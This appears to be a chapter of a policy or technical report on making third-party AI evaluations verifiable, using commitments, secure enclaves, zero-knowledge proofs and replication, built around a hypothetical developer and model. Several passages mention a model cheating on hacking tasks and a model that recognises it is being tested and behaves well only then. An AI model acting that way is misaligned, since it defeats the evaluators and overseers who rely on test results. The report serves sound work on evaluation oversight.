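The order of the commitments can reduce the risk of contamination. If Northfield commits to N4 on Monday and the laboratory writes its tasks on Tuesday, those tasks can't have been in N4's training data. This takes much less work than searching the data, but the laboratory needs new tasks for every model, and N4 may still have trained on similar tasks.

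Commitments also stop either side from changing the rules later. If the scoring code counts a stolen flag as a failure, Northfield can't change that rule after seeing the 16 disputed flags. Northfield could still commit to 27 versions of N4 and reveal only the best one, so the commitments should go into a public log, where readers can count them.

A commitment doesn't show which model was tested. Someone has to watch the run, or a computer has to record it in a way that the computer's owner can't fake.

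### Computers that their owners can't look into

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives two reasons why developers guard their weights: the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and leaked weights could endanger national security. The laboratory also needs to keep its tasks secret, and testing N4 on Northfield's servers would expose them.

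An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can protect both secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognize the chip's signature. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also produces an attestation, which is a signed hash of the software it has loaded. The laboratory can compare this hash with that of software it has already inspected, and send its tasks only if the two match.

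Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for AI audits. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to fit in their enclave and ran it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, so it produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

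The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this appears to be a mistake. In its price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, while the ordinary cores cost roughly 21.7 times as much. Using the enclave roughly doubled the cost compared with the ordinary cores, and the rest of the gap comes from not using a GPU.

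Newer chips have largely removed the slowdown from confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the output of a 229-billion-parameter model with and without this protection on up to eight GPUs. With good settings, the protection reduced output by about 1 to 3 percent, but poor settings could reduce it by 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from a low figure, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports overheads below 7 percent on an earlier generation of chips. Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine and did not examine whether the protection resists attack.

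### From commitment to certificate

Suppose a laboratory has written 200 new hacking tasks and wants to run them on N4. A test that combines the designs of Schnabl et al. and Trask et al. could go as follows.

1. Northfield and the laboratory log their commitments. They also agree on the harness and on who will receive which results.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. The renter can switch it off but has no other special powers.
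3. Both check the attestation to see that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
4. Each submits its code for the other to approve. Either may black out secret parts if a program confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Northfield sends the encrypted weights and the laboratory sends the encrypted tasks. The enclave hashes both and stops if they don't match the commitments.
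6. The enclave runs the tasks, scores them and signs a statement that the model with this hash solved 28 of the 200 tasks with that hash.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys its keys, and the signed statement goes into the public log as the certificate.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield | The score; the visible part of the scoring code | The tasks, the answer keys and N4's answers |
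| The laboratory | The score; N4's answers, if Northfield agreed to this | The weights and any blacked-out code |
| The cloud company | That a job ran, and for how long | The weights, tasks and answers |
| The public | The hashes, the score and the signature | Everything else |

The laboratory should insist on seeing N4's answers and the record of its actions. If it received only the total score, it could not discover cheating that its scoring code had missed. Northfield may object that detailed records reveal how N4 works, so the two parties should settle this in the first step.

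### Trials with real models

Government institutes have taken part in two trials of this method. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first, a small test in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the test. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test set was five rows of a biology dataset, so the test involved no real secrets.

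The second trial, in 2026, used a commercial model and unpublished tests. Google announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that MLCommons, an industry consortium, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model on its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

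Trask and colleagues disclose several ways the pilot fell short of the full design. Removing Google's proprietary components from the software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to run some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from a dishonest cloud company, but here Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model. The pilot therefore protects well against an accidental leak of the prompts into training data, but less well against a deliberate one.

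The trial also produced no certificate. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test, so readers would have to trust AVERI's grading even if the enclave worked perfectly. The technical report gives no scores, and its authors all work for organizations that took part.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fits on one GPU, while the largest models need many machines. Trask and colleagues say the next step is to handle those larger models, but they found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing did. Standard contracts and software that evaluators have already inspected would save much of that time. NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

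### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies a compact type of these proofs to AI scores. The method first translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions. The developer then runs the model on the test and, for each output, computes a proof that some set of weights with the published hash satisfies all the conditions. The developer bundles these proofs with the score, and anyone can check the bundle without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

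Customers can use the same method to check which model they are using. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge Northfield to prove that it came from weights with the certified hash. If Northfield secretly used a cheaper model for 5 percent of requests, 60 random challenges would include at least one of those requests about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A challenge to one of those requests would expose Northfield unless N4 could have given the same answer.

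The problem is that producing a proof takes so much computing. South and colleagues tested models ranging from simple regressions to a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters. Checking a proof for the language model took under three seconds, but producing it took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, so a 100-token answer would take more than three days of computing, although many computers could share the work. The model that Asad and Grunseid ran in an enclave has about 900,000 times as many parameters as this tiny language model.

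Methods have improved since 2024 but are still far from working at frontier scale. *NanoZK* (2026) measured proofs for small pieces of a language model and only projected what proofs for a model the size of GPT-2 would require. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates techniques for overseeing AI in use, puts the overhead orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable and found no product among the four vendors it reviewed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tries to prove facts about the outcome of training and describes efficient auditing of this kind for large language models as "largely open".

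Even if proofs were fast, Northfield would see the secret tasks, because it has to run N4 on them to produce the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better suited to public benchmarks and challenges from customers, and enclaves to secret hacking tasks.

### What a valid signature leaves open

An enclave would sign a score even if the answer keys were wrong or the harness was weak. South and colleagues concede that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

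N4 might also detect that it is being tested. An enclave can hide the tasks from Northfield's staff but not from N4, which has to read them. If a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test, a hash check won't reveal this, because its weights are the same when it later misbehaves. Using an isolated machine with imitation targets may make the test easier to detect.

A certificate for N4 also doesn't establish which model customers get, unless Northfield attests to that as well. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' design, the public service also runs in an enclave, which loads only weights with the audited hash and attaches a signed statement to every answer. The overhead is a few percent, which seems acceptable. But any update to the weights changes the hash, so Northfield would need a new certificate after even a trivial one. The attestation would also have to cover the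 safety filters and tools around the model.

Northfield might run a second, unrestricted model on other, undisclosed computers. Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level requires ruling out material deception by a company, so auditors would need evidence about all of its computing.

The hardware can fail too. Researchers have broken enclaves by sending them malicious interrupts and giving them a false memory layout. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose which signature to trust, but they point out that one broken enclave is enough to leak the secrets. If three types of hardware each have an independent 5 percent chance of being broken, the chance that all three signatures are worthless is about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks the weights or tasks rises from 5 to 14 percent. A certifier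 might accept that risk for tasks it plans to retire soon, but a developer probably wouldn't accept it for its weights.

### Asking a second certifier to repeat the test

Replication is an older way to check a result, and it needs no special equipment. A second certifier runs the test again and compares the results.

The results will rarely match exactly. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three setups and got 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent on the same knowledge test, which they attribute to randomness in how the model chooses its words. If the second certifier writes its own tasks, the choice of tasks adds further random variation. With 200 tasks each, chance could plausibly explain a difference of up to about seven percentage points between the two results for N4. A second result from 7 to 21 percent would therefore be compatible with the first certifier's 14 percent,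 even though 21 percent is over Northfield's threshold.

Replication is therefore a poor way to catch a certifier that has secretly lowered a score by two points, and a signed record is much better. A second certifier is more useful for finding mistakes that a signed record would only preserve, such as a weak harness or an answer key that rejects good solutions. For example, the second certifier might give a model a stricter automated reply than UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra and see whether the attacks stop.

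Two institutes learn more about each other's errors if each commits to its result before seeing the other's than if they test jointly. The British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly. The second institute also needs good records of the first test. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the international network of AI institutes has published guidance on evaluations that covers which logs are appropriate.

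Replication makes leaks more likely because another organization gets the tasks, and it also requires the developer to grant access twice. The technical tools reduce both problems. A second certifier can run the first one's tasks in an enclave without seeing them, and it can use the published hash to confirm that Northfield has supplied the same N4.

### Which duties the tools can take over

These tools could do much of a certifier's clerical work. With an enclave, the laboratory doesn't have to trust Northfield with its tasks, and the public doesn't have to trust the laboratory to count correctly or test the right version. A public log can replace a registrar who records what each side promised before the test. If the public service also runs in an enclave, software can do the routine checks on the deployed version.

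People would still have to write the tasks, check the answer keys, try hard to draw out the model's abilities and decide what the score means. Somebody also has to inspect the software before anyone relies on its hash, and check the log for tests that began but never produced a result. Unlike an enclave, a certifier can interview an engineer who says that managers moved the threshold, and can be sued for carelessly passing a system.

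Auditors who need to look inside a model would also need more than a signed score. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would show evaluators what happens inside a model without revealing its weights. The hardware is ready, according to the paper, but somebody still has to build and validate the part that evaluators would use.

Cryptography also cannot make a developer take part. For example, it could not have made Anthropic give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. An enclave might ease a developer's worry about stolen weights, but a developer that fears the result will still refuse unless a law or an important customer requires the test.

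If an enclave signs the score, the laboratory has little opportunity to falsify it, so an accreditation body has less need for strict rules about who may run the test. The rules on shareholdings, fees and later employment could then focus on the people who choose the tasks, approve the harness and write the conclusion.
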